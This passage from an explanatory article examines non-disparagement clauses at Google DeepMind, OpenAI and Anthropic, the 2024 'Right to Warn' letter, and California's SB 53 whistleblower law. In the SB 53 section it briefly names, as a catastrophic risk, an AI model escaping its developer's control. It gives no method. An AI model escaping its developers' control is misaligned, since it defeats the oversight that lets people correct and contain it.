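OpenAI had a similar dispute in May 2024. It had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the American news site Vox exposed the arrangement.

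OpenAI's arrangement was harsher in one way, because it threatened people with a large and immediate loss, while Google is not reported to tie silence to shares. But Kokotajlo could keep his freedom to speak by refusing to sign when he left. Liguori had no such choice, because she had accepted the ban when she joined Google, before she knew what she might want to criticise.

OpenAI's remedy was also more complete. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees they were released from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Google could do the same for Liguori and others who have left, and a written release would be worth much more to them than the assurance.

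In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to prohibit non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, according to fingaz.co.zw's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards and regulators. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblowing law didn't go far enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

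Google had more than two years' warning that some AI researchers, including some from its own lab, objected to clauses like this one, yet its existing British contracts still contained the lifetime ban when Liguori resigned. It therefore seems less likely that Google would have given its assurance in the autumn of 2026 without public embarrassment.

Removing a gag clause doesn't make it safe to object from inside a company. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats a later round of firings at OpenAI as evidence that AI companies shouldn't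 police themselves. Koch is an advocate who helps AI whistleblowers, but the basic point is sound. An employer that can't sue its critics can still dismiss them, and the real reason for a dismissal is often hard to prove.

### Is Google's clause the strictest?

Steinhorn reports that Liguori, after some research, found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. The article doesn't describe her research. Employment contracts are mostly private, so a thorough check would have been difficult.

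The claim is plausible for OpenAI today if the company has kept to its 2024 changes. It would have been harder to defend before then, because OpenAI's clause also lasted for life and carried a financial threat.

Anthropic once used similar terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had started removing them in June, had never tied them to vested equity, and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. If Anthropic finished removing them, its contracts are now less restrictive than the old ones at DeepMind. His account suggests that Google was not unusual in putting such a term into contracts abroad, although he didn't say how long Anthropic's terms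 lasted.

Meta, which obtained the order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, has enforced its clause more harshly than Google is known to have done. But her clause was in a severance agreement, so it doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers must accept when they join. Too little is public about xAI's contracts to compare them.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who had just left OpenAI and Anthropic were warning publicly about AI's risks. Their warnings don't show that no clause restrained them, since Liguori also warned publicly while a lifetime ban applied to her. Her claim about the labs' current contracts may well be right, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

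### Would California's law help?

California's newer law on AI whistleblowers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, and from punishing those who report one. Unlike the British law, it specifically names catastrophic risks from AI. These include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

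The law also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer working on power grids would probably not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not interviews with the press. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which would exclude much of what worries critics of the Pentagon agreement.

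SB 53 probably doesn't protect DeepMind's staff in London. Google has its headquarters in California, but the state's employment laws mainly protect people who work there, and SB 53 doesn't clearly cover staff abroad. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass broader protections for AI whistleblowers, but a US law would not necessarily cover DeepMind's British employees either.
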